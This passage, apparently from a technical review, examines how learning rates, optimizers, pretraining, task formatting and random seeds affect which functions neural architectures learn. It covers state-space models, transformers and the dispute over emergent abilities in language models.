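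Both kinds of limit appear in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026). Theory shows that the width of Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, must grow at least roughly in proportion to R, a measure of the size of the task. In practice, the width needed grew with the square of R between R = 8 and R = 64. At R = 128, no width tested reached the target score of 0.8, and doubling the width from 8,192 to 16,384 lowered the best score from 0.283 to 0.186. A wider network can always match a narrower one by leaving the extra units unused, so the drop must come from training.

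Boesch and Wee repeated the learning-rate check on recall with 32 pairs and very small networks. They compared the official version of Mamba-2 with their own recurrent design, which combines a DeltaNet-style update with a short convolution.

| Learning rate | Mamba-2 | DeltaNet-style design |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.867 | 0.967 |
| 0.003 | 0.955 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.606 | 0.330 |

Tuning more than halved the gap, from 0.100 to 0.045, but did not remove it. At the highest learning rate, the order reversed because most runs of the DeltaNet-style design collapsed.

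Boesch and Wee disagree with Okpekpe and Orvieto about Mamba's convolution. When Boesch and Wee removed it from their version of Mamba-2, accuracy never rose above 0.172 at any of the three learning rates they tried. Removing it from the DeltaNet-style design lowered accuracy by 0.47 at a shared learning rate but by only 0.13 after tuning. The disagreement about Mamba may come from the much smaller state, the different version of Mamba or the coarser grid of learning rates. Boesch and Wee also note that their Mamba-2 trains less well than the official one.

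The narrow learning-rate window does not appear in every experiment either. In a sweep on a different recall task, *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that pure state-space models tolerated a surprisingly wide range of learning rates, while some hybrids with a few attention layers had narrow windows. The ranking of the architectures stayed mostly the same for rates between 0.0001 and 0.001.

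### Can an optimizer select a different function?

In the cases so far, the learning rate determined whether training succeeded at all. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that even among networks that fit their data, the choice of optimizer may affect which function is learned. A neural network's loss surface has many minima, and different optimizers take different paths across it, so they may end at different functions. If the surface had only one minimum, every optimizer that converged would reach it, and the choice would affect only speed.

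They define an architecture's *effective expressivity* as the set of functions that training can reach. For example, recurrent networks are Turing complete with suitable weights, but the path to those weights may cross regions where the gradient almost vanishes, so the networks that gradient descent can reach may not be Turing complete. This is a conjecture, since they don't prove that any particular function is out of reach.

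Pascanu and colleagues compared Adam, or its common variant AdamW, with an optimizer called Shampoo. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, according to the size of its recent gradients. Shampoo also accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together. In one experiment, small networks learned three versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. The researchers tuned each optimizer separately and gave all of them the same starting weights, with ten seeds. The networks trained with Shampoo finished with the highest average accuracy across the three tasks, because they lost less accuracy on the earlier ones.

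In the other experiment, a network trained first on 0s and 1s, then on 2s and 3s, and so on. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate didn't help. With Shampoo, it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

The optimizer changed what these networks retained, but both experiments are about forgetting in very small networks, and neither compares architectures. They also don't show that only one optimizer can reach a particular function, because networks trained with Adam can learn all ten digits when the examples are mixed. Pascanu and colleagues describe the experiments as closer to thought experiments.

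*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) gives better evidence that the choice of optimizer can change which function a network learns. Muon is a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. It splits the update into independent directions and makes them all the same size, so the network learns weak patterns as fast as strong ones. Ordinary gradient descent tends to learn the strongest pattern first.

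One experiment used a task with seven input formats and seven output formats. The underlying rule always mapped the numbers 1 to 4 to four fixed outputs, but each input format encoded the numbers differently. The training data covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of formats. A network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic optimizer, learned the shared rule and applied it to the other 35 pairings. When trained with a simplified version of the Muon optimizer, the same network fitted the 14 pairings perfectly but failed to generalize to the rest.

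Neither SGD nor Muon is better on all data. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained image classifiers on digits with one added pixel whose position revealed the answer. When the pixel was faint, classifiers trained with SGD relied more on the digit's shape than those trained with Muon. When it was bright, the SGD classifiers relied on the pixel, and the Muon classifiers did better. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) is more favourable to Muon, but it compares Muon with Adam, not SGD.

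The learning rate and the optimizer's rule may also act in different ways. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, studied optimizers that change each weight by

−η · m / (v + ε)ᵖ.

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient and ε is a tiny constant. With p = 0, all weights share the same scaling. With p = 1/2, as in Adam, a weight with v = 0.0001 gets ten times the scaling of one with v = 0.01. When Zhang and colleagues compared networks at the same training loss, most effects of the learning rate disappeared, but p still affected how training divided its updates among the weights. This suggests that the learning rate mainly controls how far training progresses. However, the comparison can't include runs that never reach the chosen loss, which are the runs that made Mamba look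 incapable of recall.

### Architecture rankings in language models

Muon has become a serious rival to AdamW for training language models, so researchers have begun to compare architectures under both. In *Linear Attention Architectures*, Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026) trained a standard transformer and four recurrent designs related to DeltaNet, each with about 350 million weights, on 15 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They trained each recurrent design both alone and with some standard attention layers mixed in, making nine architectures in all.

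Muon lowered the final loss of all nine, by between 0.034 and 0.064. This changed the gaps between them but hardly changed the ranking. Only two neighbours swapped places, and their losses under AdamW had differed by just 0.003. Each result comes from a single run, so the swap could easily be chance.

Part of Muon's advantage on at least one of the recurrent designs may come from an AdamW learning rate that was too low. The main comparison used 0.0003 there, but in shorter runs by Cerruti and colleagues, AdamW worked best at about 0.001 for the recurrent hybrids and about 0.0003 for the standard transformer. Standard attention was also the most sensitive to the learning rate in these shorter runs, the opposite of what Okpekpe and Orvieto found with Mamba on recall.

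Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, tuned each architecture separately. They compared a standard transformer with one that had no feed-forward layers, the layers that process each position on its own. The attention-only network had more attention layers to compensate, so both had about 24 million weights. After 5 billion tokens with AdamW, their losses were:

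| Learning rate | Attention-only | Standard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00015 | 2.361 | 2.305 | 0.056 |
| 0.0003 | 2.293 | 2.254 | 0.039 |
| 0.0006 | 2.267 | 2.230 | 0.037 |
| 0.0012 | 2.321 | 2.219 | 0.102 |
| Best for each | 2.267 | 2.199 | 0.068 |

The standard transformer did better at every learning rate tested on both architectures, but its lead was almost three times as large at 0.0012 as at 0.0006. The better optimizer at this stage also depended on the architecture. Compared with AdamW, Muon lowered the attention-only network's loss by 0.022 but raised the standard transformer's by 0.017. In separate runs of 30 billion tokens, the choice of optimizer changed either loss by only about 0.002. A short experiment could therefore have made matching the optimizer to the architecture seem more important than it was after longer training.

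Other comparisons find that the benefit of an optimizer depends on the architecture:

- *OmniOpt* (2026) ranked optimizers on four language-model architectures at two sizes. An optimizer called SOAP kept a stable rank, while Muon's depended on the architecture.
- *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) found that Muon helped a model that reuses its layers several times much more than the ordinary version of the same model.
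- *Convergent Evolution* (2026) examined how networks represent numbers internally. Muon gave better results than AdamW for a transformer and a gated version of DeltaNet, but slightly worse ones for Mamba-2. The LSTM did badly with both.

The optimizer can also affect how much of its width a network uses. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, widened the feed-forward layers of a transformer and measured how many independent directions their activity occupied. For rare words, doubling the width multiplied this number by about 1.4 with AdamW and 2.0 with Muon (scaling exponents of 0.44 and 1.02). Some networks trained with different optimizers reached the same loss but still differed on this measure. Changing the optimizer often had a larger effect than the architectural changes Jha and Reagen tried.

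More directions don't necessarily mean better performance. Separately, *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found that Muon learns rare classes better than Adam, and proved a version of this result for a one-layer model. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) pretrained and fine-tuned a model with 1.2 billion weights, using either Muon for both stages or AdamW for both. With the longer of two pretraining runs, the Muon-trained model solved 33.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 27.8% for the AdamW-trained model.

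### Does a capacity count if it appears at only one learning rate?

If a Mamba model of a given width reliably solves recall at even one learning rate, then the right weights exist and gradient descent can find them. This refutes the claim that Mamba cannot do recall at that width. Failures at other learning rates are failures of training and don't change what the architecture can do.

But such a success is weak evidence of what ordinary training will produce. Developers don't know in advance where the window lies, and they can make only a few attempts with a large model. If each learning rate in a grid is three times the previous one, the grid can miss any window narrower than a factor of three. Delétang and colleagues tried only three rates for each architecture in their main experiment, so a missed window could explain some of the failures they found.

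The range of learning rates that work also depends partly on the architecture. Okpekpe and Orvieto used the same kind of training for Mamba and DeltaNet, and DeltaNet succeeded over a much wider range. An architecture that succeeds only in a narrow range can learn the task, but it is less likely to do so in a typical run.

Two architectures can therefore have the same best score and still differ in how often they reach it. To find the best score, the learning-rate search must cover a range wide enough that performance gets worse at both ends. Ndubuaku and colleagues ensured this by extending the range whenever the best rate lay at its edge. Each optimizer also needs its own search. In fine-tuning experiments, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that Muon's best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's and that Muon's performance fell more steeply above its best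 rate.

The share of settings that work matters more when the tuning budget is small. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW on small language and image models. With equal amounts of data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons. With equal training time, AdamW was ahead on language because Muon's steps took longer. A single randomly chosen setting would be expected to fall short of the best available result by 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW.

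Because of the same trade-off, Collins and colleagues had already recommended the simple recurrent network to developers who have plenty of compute for training but need a model that takes little compute to run, and a gated network to developers with little compute for training.

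## Does pretraining remove an architecture's limits?

Most of the networks described so far started from random weights and trained on one task. Language model developers instead *pretrain* a network on a large body of general data, usually by having it predict the next word, and then *fine-tune* it by training it further on narrower data. A pretrained network starts a new task from very different weights, so limits found in networks trained from scratch may not apply to it.

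The evidence is mixed. In one study, pretraining almost closed a large gap between transformers and a state-space model. In another, a pretrained transformer still failed on the tasks that are theoretically hard for its architecture.

### Pretraining on the task's own data

The Long Range Arena is a set of six tests on long inputs. Transformers trained from scratch had done much worse on it than S4, an early state-space model, and researchers cited these low scores as a reason to develop new architectures. *Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023) argued that training from scratch had exaggerated the difference.

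Researchers had reason to avoid pretraining in such comparisons, because a network pretrained on more or better data would have an unfair advantage. Amos and colleagues solved this problem with *self-pretraining*, which uses only the task's own training inputs. They hid part of each input, such as half the pixels of an image or 15% of the characters of a text, and trained the network to fill in the gaps. They then trained it on the task's answers. In some experiments, they pretrained the network to predict the next symbol instead of filling in gaps, which worked about equally well.

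| Task | Transformer, from scratch | Transformer, self-pretrained | S4, from scratch | S4, self-pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested list operations | 47.9 | 61.5 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| Sentiment of film reviews, read by character | 79.1 | 91.0 | 86.8 | 90.3 |
| Similarity of two documents | 82.3 | 91.6 | 90.9 | 88.7 |
| Small photographs, read by pixel | 75.0 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| Tracing a curve in a picture (1,024 pixels) | 76.6 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.9 |
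| The same with 16,384 pixels | 84.7 | 93.0 | 96.4 | 96.9 |
| Average | 74.3 | 86.2 | 86.1 | 86.8 |

The gap between the averages shrank from 11.8 points to 0.5, but S4 still led by three to four points on the photographs and the larger pictures.

Self-pretraining takes extra computation, which might have explained the gains. To check, Amos and colleagues fixed the total number of passes through the data and varied the share spent on self-pretraining. When self-pretraining took a fifth of the passes, the transformer's score rose from 75.0% to 84.5% on the photographs and from 79.1% to 90.2% on the film reviews. S4 gained two points on the reviews and lost a little on the photographs. Making the network larger did not make up for skipping self-pretraining. On the photographs, a self-pretrained transformer with a million weights scored 84.8%, while one with ten million weights trained from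 scratch scored 77.9%.

Self-pretraining seems to have supplied an inductive bias that S4's designers had built in by hand. S4 starts from weights chosen to make its memory fade slowly. Amos and colleagues also tested a much simpler linear recurrent network that started from ordinary random weights. On four of the tasks, it averaged 55.0% when trained from scratch and 80.5% after self-pretraining, close to the 82.9% of a standard S4 trained from scratch.

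Pretraining on general text was less effective at providing this bias. A small language model pretrained on a large text collection averaged 68.0% on the benchmark. The same network with random weights averaged 62.8%, but the transformer that Amos and colleagues had trained from scratch did better than both. The language model also had to adapt to reading single characters and pixels, so the kind of data isn't the only possible cause.

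Amos and colleagues suspected that other comparisons of models trained from scratch, including the Chomsky-hierarchy experiments of Delétang and colleagues, underestimate architectures in the same way. But those experiments tested networks on strings much longer than those in training, which is a different problem from the Long Range Arena, where test and training inputs come from the same range of lengths.

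### Looking up a symbol's neighbour

The most informative experiments with pretrained transformers on longer inputs test two basic operations, retrieving a symbol from the input and copying the input. Transformers can do both with pairs of *attention heads*, the units within an attention layer that each select which earlier positions to read from.

Suppose the input is 4 k 7 2 9, followed by the query k, and the network has to output the symbol to the right of the first k. In an early layer, one head records at every position which symbol came just before it, so the position of the 7 stores the information that k precedes it. In a later layer, an *induction head* attends to the position that k precedes and copies the symbol there, 7. One-layer transformers could not do this two-step lookup in the recall experiments.

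The architecture makes it no harder to retrieve the symbol to the left of k than the symbol to the right. The position of the first k already stores the information that 4 came before it, so an *anti-induction head* can search for that k itself and copy the 4 stored there.

### A programming language for rules that work at every length

Researchers use a small programming language called C-RASP (Counting RASP) to predict which of these operations a transformer will learn for inputs of any length. A C-RASP program computes a few values at each position of the input. It can check which symbol is at a position, count how many positions so far meet a condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine yes-or-no answers. It can't fetch the symbol at an arbitrary position, such as the 37th.

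Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, added two limited uses of position. A program in the extended language, which later papers call C-RASP[pos], can refer to positions at a fixed distance, such as the one just before, and to repeating patterns, such as every second position. One of their examples checks whether a string of a's and b's contains "ab" anywhere. On the string baaba, it computes these values:

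| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | b | a | a | b | a |
| Is the previous symbol an a? | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Does an "ab" end here? | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Number of "ab"s so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The count at the last position is at least 1, so the answer is yes. The same few lines work for a string of any length.

Huang and colleagues proved a link between such programs and learning, though only for an idealized learner. For each length n, this learner picks a transformer of nearly the lowest complexity among those that give the right output on all inputs up to length n/2. Complexity grows with the number of layers and heads, the size and precision of the weights, and the strength of attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP[pos] program exists for the task, then from some n onwards, every transformer the learner picks is correct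 on all inputs up to length n. The proof works because a bound on complexity leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms, and each wrong one fails at some input length, so the learner can't pick any of them once the training inputs are long enough.

The theorem does not directly apply to real training, which uses gradient descent on a sample of inputs, but its predictions have held up well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols from 17 regular languages. They had found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. On strings of 101 to 150 symbols, the transformers succeeded on the 13 and failed on the other four. Parity is one of the tasks with no program, which fits the transformer's repeated failures on it.

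*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account of length generalization its authors know of. It also says that no general method can compute how long the training inputs have to be, which it describes as a serious gap. A developer therefore can't tell from the existence of a C-RASP program whether training on inputs of 100 symbols will be enough.

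### Ten tasks and their predicted difficulty

In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) used C-RASP[pos] to ask whether pretraining overcomes the limits found in small transformers. They chose five kinds of retrieval and copying, each in two directions.

| Task | Input | Right or forward | Left or backward | Program exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour of a symbol that occurs once | 4 k 7 2 9, query k | 7 | 4 | Yes |
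| Neighbour of its first occurrence | 4 k 7 2 k 9, query k | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| Neighbour of its last occurrence | 4 k 7 2 k 9, query k | 9 | 2 | No |
| Copying without repeated symbols | a 7 k | a 7 k | k 7 a | Yes |
| Copying with repeated symbols | 7 a 7 b | 7 a 7 b | b 7 a 7 | No |

Transformers can express all ten tasks. The theory is about whether they will learn a solution that works on longer inputs, and it predicts no difference between the two directions.

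Finding the first occurrence of a symbol is easier than finding the last because each position in these transformers can look only at earlier positions. A position can mark itself as the first occurrence by checking that its symbol has not appeared before, but it cannot check whether the symbol will appear again. Counting doesn't help, because the inputs k7k9 and k9k7 each contain the pairs "k7" and "k9" once, but a different symbol follows the last k in each. The formal proof is more involved because it has to rule out every possible program.

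Huang and colleagues prove their result on copying with repeats by measuring how much information the second half of a text can use about the first. A C-RASP[pos] program passes only a fixed number of counts from the first half to the second. A count up to 1,000 takes about 10 bits, whereas a string of 1,000 random 0s and 1s takes 1,000 bits. Doubling the string's length adds one bit to each count but another 1,000 bits to what the network has to copy, so any fixed program eventually can't pass on enough information to copy the string.

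### Pretrained models prefer one direction

Veitsman and colleagues first gave the tasks to pretrained Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Each prompt contained up to five worked examples and a new string of 10 to 50 symbols. They used 1,500 strings at each length and, for retrieval, 20 prompt templates.

In every matched pair of tasks, the models retrieved better to the right than to the left, or copied better forwards than backwards. The difference persisted when the prompt contained only examples, so the words "left" and "right" can't have caused it. Larger and instruction-tuned models did better on the leftward tasks, but a clear gap remained.

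The theory does not predict this asymmetry, and it also did poorly at predicting which tasks the models would do well. The models were almost perfect at copying strings with repeated symbols, although no program exists for that task, but did badly at finding the neighbour of a first occurrence, for which there is a program. However, the theory concerns whether a rule keeps working as inputs get longer, and strings of 50 symbols are short for these models.

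Copying errors appeared on longer texts. Veitsman and colleagues generated paragraphs of about 500 tokens of lorem ipsum, shuffling and repeating some of the words. The models made occasional mistakes, nearly all of them starting at a token that had different continuations in different parts of the paragraph. For example, one sentence ended in "tempora magnam", but "velit" had followed "magnam" earlier in the text. The model wrote "velit" and then inserted text that did not belong there. An induction head would make this mistake because it copies what followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and such a token has more than one continuation to copy.

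Given the same kind of prompt, even the smaller models perfectly copied 500-token passages from recent research papers. Ordinary prose also contains many ambiguous tokens, so the models probably used its meaning to choose the right continuation. Pretraining therefore helps models copy real text, even if it leaves the underlying weakness in place.

### Fine-tuning on 100 symbols and testing on 200

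A pretrained model might fail on a task because pretraining gave it biases that don't suit the task or because its architecture makes a general solution hard to learn. Veitsman and colleagues used fine-tuning to separate these explanations. They trained a copy of a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights, pretrained on text, on each of the ten tasks with inputs of up to 100 symbols. They then tested each copy on inputs of 101 to 200 symbols.

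The researchers took two precautions to make the test fairer. They shifted the position numbers by a random amount in every training example so that the model trained on all the positions it would need, as with randomized encodings. In the retrieval tests, they placed every occurrence of the query symbol in the first half of the input, so a model that relied on nearby symbols would fail.

All ten models fitted their training data. On the longer inputs, the results divided exactly as the theory predicted:

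- **Program exists (six tasks).** Accuracy stayed perfect, including on the leftward and backward tasks.
- **No program exists (four tasks).** Accuracy fell, whichever direction the task used.

The difference between left and right largely disappeared. Pretraining had apparently caused the difference, since text gives a model much more practice at predicting what comes next than at recalling what came before. Measurements inside the models support this. Fine-tuning on forward copying strengthened the induction heads, and fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads. When the researchers disabled the induction heads of the fine-tuned models, forward copying dropped to zero and backward copying was unaffected. When they disabled the anti-induction heads, backward copying dropped to zero and forward copying was unaffected.

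The match between theory and results is impressive, but it amounts to fewer than ten independent confirmations, because the two directions of each task behave alike and all four failures come from two difficulties, last occurrences and repeated symbols. The fine-tuning runs also used a single learning rate, and a different one might have improved results on the four failed tasks. However, small transformers trained from scratch succeeded and failed on the same tasks, even after a search over learning rates and network sizes.

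Veitsman and colleagues also acknowledge that they fine-tuned only one model, of modest size, and prompted models from only two families, neither of them recurrent. They did not examine the pretraining data, so they don't know which lengths count as familiar for the models they prompted. They also leave open whether the problem matters for a model whose training already covers very long inputs.

The original theorem is also limited to transformers with learned position numbers, like GPT-2, or with no position encodings. Llama and Qwen use *rotary* encodings, which represent the distance between two symbols. In the experiments from scratch, small transformers with rotary encodings learned retrieval for longer inputs. They did not fully generalize when trained directly on copying without repeats, even though a program exists for that task. The researchers got perfect copies only by applying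 a retrieval network once for each symbol.

### Better starting weights and the same hard tasks

The results of Amos and colleagues and of Veitsman and colleagues are compatible because the experiments measure different things. On the Long Range Arena, a network succeeds if it learns a function that is correct on inputs like those in training. Many functions meet that standard, and self-pretraining gives the network starting weights from which it learns a better one. In Veitsman and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, every model already met that standard, and the failures occurred on inputs up to twice as long as those in training.

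Pretraining can supply a missing bias towards solutions that the architecture can learn. It can also supply an unhelpful bias, such as a preference for rightward retrieval, which further training can correct. Nobody has shown that pretraining lets transformers learn a solution that works at all lengths for a task outside C-RASP[pos]. This doesn't establish the stronger conclusion of Veitsman and colleagues that pretraining cannot overcome the architecture's fundamental limits on length. Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that an idealized learner succeeds on tasks in C-RASP[pos], but it does not rule out success at twice the training length on other tasks. Results from one fine-tuned model also can't settle the question for larger models with different pretraining.

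Pretraining may also matter in practice without changing the limit. A model that can correctly copy only up to 50 symbols when some repeat, or up to 500 tokens of real prose, has no general copying procedure but may still meet most users' needs. Users who need exact copies of long strings without meaning, such as DNA sequences or cryptographic keys, have more reason to worry. Veitsman and colleagues suggest giving the model a copy-and-paste tool for such cases.

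### Brackets before text

If pretraining works by supplying a bias, data with no meaning might supply it too. Several groups have tested this by briefly training language models on artificial strings before training them on text.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, proposed that the best strings would have two properties. They should have nested structure, as human language does, and they should come from a language that a C-RASP program can define, so that transformers learn it robustly. The researchers compared four languages:

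| Language | Example | Nested structure? | Definable in C-RASP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets of one type | ((())) | Yes | Yes |
| Brackets of several types, properly nested | ([{}]) | Yes | No |
| Brackets of several types that may cross | ([{])} | Yes | Yes |
| A string followed by its copy | 123123 | No | No |

A model can track brackets that are allowed to cross by keeping only one count per bracket type. Proper nesting also requires each closing bracket to match the most recent unclosed one, which is another case of looking up a last occurrence.

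The crossing brackets worked best. A model with a billion weights, trained on about 30 million tokens of bracket strings and then on English web text, needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that a model trained only on English reached after 1.63 billion, or 33% fewer. In smaller models, the copying language did not lower the loss on English after any amount of training, and random strings raised it. Strings with the same short-range statistics as the brackets, but without the matching rule, worked less well than real bracket strings. The models also kept using what they had learned from the brackets. When Hu and colleagues removed half the attention heads from a model after its English training, it did much better with the heads that had mattered for brackets than with a random half.

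Four languages are too few to confirm the proposed rule, and one comparison goes against it. Properly nested brackets of several types came second, ahead of single-type brackets, although of the two only the single-type language is definable in C-RASP. The single-type language has two symbols and the other three languages have 128, which may explain the result. Bracket training beyond an optimal amount also made the later learning of English worse.

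Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, tried a wider range of artificial data, including sorted lists, reversed strings and the contents of a simulated stack. They first tested two-layer transformers, using ten seeds. In one task, associative recall with 30 key-value pairs, training first on balanced brackets raised accuracy from about 10% to 98%. The benefits disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols of the artificial strings.

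Two attention layers are enough for this lookup, so the brackets must have helped training find the solution. But the wrong artificial data can reduce accuracy. A network that first practised removing duplicates from a list scored 44.6% on adding reversed numbers, compared with 76.4% with no practice. On the key lookup, the same practice raised accuracy only from 11.3% to 18.9%. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the attention layers from the practice stage and reset the others to random values, accuracy on the lookup reached 88.9%. The useful bias was in the attention layers, and the other layers had learned something that interfered with it.

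Models with up to 1.3 billion weights also benefited. In the main experiments, artificial data equal to 0.1% to 0.3% of the normal training set improved results on English, computer code and mathematics. After training on a little artificial data, models reached the usual loss with 55% of the normal data for English, 67% for code and 86% for mathematics. These savings, like those of Hu and colleagues, come from training runs far shorter than those of commercial models and may shrink in longer ones. The tests on artificial tasks used inputs from the same distribution as the training data, so they give no evidence that procedural pretraining helps with longer inputs.

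### Rewriting a task so that counting solves it

Changing the form of a task has done more for length generalization than pretraining has. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, studied transformers that write out intermediate steps before answering, a method called *chain of thought*. Earlier proofs that chain of thought makes transformers Turing complete concern only expressive capacity. Kraus and colleagues proved that with a fixed set of symbols, the chains that C-RASP[pos] programs can produce solve only problems in the class TC⁰, to which transformers that answer immediately are already confined.

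Within that class, whether a transformer generalizes depends on the format of the steps. Kraus and colleagues trained networks to compute parity by writing "even" and "odd" alternately, starting with "even", until they had written one more word than there were 1s in the input. For 1101, the steps are even, odd, even, odd, and the last word is the answer. At each step the network only has to compare two counts, which C-RASP allows. Transformers trained from scratch with this format on sequences of up to 30 tokens still worked at twice that length, while those trained with a more conventional format failed.

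A similar trick works for last occurrences. Suppose a program sets a variable several times and the model has to give its final value. If each line also records the change, such as 0 to 1, then 1 to 0, then 0 to 1, the model can count changes instead of finding the last line. The variable changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it must now be 1. Kraus and colleagues added such comments to short pieces of code and tested pretrained Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, which had to answer without intermediate steps. All three did much better with the comments than without them.

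For harder problems, Kraus and colleagues give each position its own label, much like the index hints that help with addition. They prove that with an unlimited supply of labels, an idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine at every length. Real models have a fixed vocabulary, but a finite set of labels can be enough for them because their input length is also limited. It is more difficult to find a suitable format for everyday problems, where it is often unclear what the labels should mark or which changes to record.

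## Does scale create capacities or make them more likely?

Some failures that look like limits of an architecture disappear in larger models of the same kind. GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion weights, did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. But PaLM, a later model that also reads in one direction, did better than guessing once it had 540 billion weights (Wei, Tay and colleagues, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2022).

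When a larger network learns a task that smaller ones didn't, it may be able to compute something that no smaller network can, or smaller networks may be able to learn the task but rarely do, with size making success more likely. A single run at each size can't distinguish between these explanations, and large models are so expensive that developers usually train each size only once.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

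Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion. For LaMDA, another family of models, the rise came at 68 billion.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists the size at which each ability appeared, but warns that these sizes are not fixed. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights scored above chance although larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, perhaps because PaLM's training data was better. Fine-tuning models to follow written instructions at first seemed to work only in models with at least 68 billion weights, but other researchers soon got a similar result with 11 billion.

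Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and the digits are independent, it gets all L digits right with probability pᴸ. For five-digit answers, steady progress on single digits then looks like a late surge:

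| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong symbols, the improvement with model size became smooth. Even under the original scoring, the smallest models did better than chance when tested on more questions. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

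Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps because classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps, showed them too. But multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, since it counts only whether the model gives the right option the highest probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the probabilities that LaMDA gave to the options, its jumps disappeared as well. They claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have such abilities.

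### Two hundred runs at each size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues considered whether training runs of the same size might differ, a possibility both sides had left out. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The networks wrote their answers in reverse and received index hints, the two aids that make longer sums easier. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

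Zhao and colleagues trained two series of networks, using 200 different seeds for every size. One series had eight attention heads per layer and between 1 and 12 layers. The other had six layers and between 1 and 12 heads per layer.

At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one with low accuracy and one with high. The most common score jumped from low to high at a particular size, much like the published curves for language models. But the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs both rose gradually through that point. The one exception was the step from two layers to three, where the change was sudden.

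To check whether the scoring had created the clusters, the researchers switched to a continuous measure. For each sum, they took the largest loss on any single symbol of the answer, then averaged over all the sums. They used the largest loss because errors are rare, and averaging over 40 mostly correct digits would hide the one that makes the answer wrong. The runs still formed two clusters, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the jumps on this task.

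The runs differed on inputs longer than any in training. In a similar counting task, even one-layer networks were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on but failed at twice that length. Chance affects results more on the longer inputs because the training examples don't determine how to handle them.

### How one run per size produces a false threshold

Single training runs can easily mislead. Suppose a network either masters a task and scores 100%, or fails and scores 0%, and the chance of success rises steadily with the network's size.

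| Weights (millions) | Chance that a run succeeds | Median score of many runs | Chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0% | 65% |
| 20 | 30% | 0% | 97% |
| 40 | 60% | 100% | over 99% |
| 80 | 80% | 100% | over 99% |
| 160 | 95% | 100% | over 99% |

If a researcher trains one network of each size, the probability of two failures followed by three successes is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 29%. The ability would then seem to appear at 40 million weights. The probability of an equally clean threshold is 12% at 20 million, 19% at 80 million and 5% at 160 million. The researcher therefore has a 65% chance of finding a clean threshold, although no size in the table is special. Two researchers could also report thresholds that differ by a factor of four.

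Repeating the runs helps only if the researcher reports the right statistic. The average score here equals the chance of success, so it rises steadily, but the median still jumps at 40 million. The best of ten runs would probably put the threshold at 10 or 20 million. The best score is the relevant one for judging whether training can reach the function at all, so the best-of-ten scores of Delétang and colleagues are weak evidence about a typical run.

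Zhao and colleagues found that when they used one seed number for every network in their counting task, accuracy stayed low and then jumped as network size increased. With another seed number, it rose almost in a straight line, though the data and settings were the same. Sharing a seed number does not make the starting weights of different-sized networks meaningfully alike.

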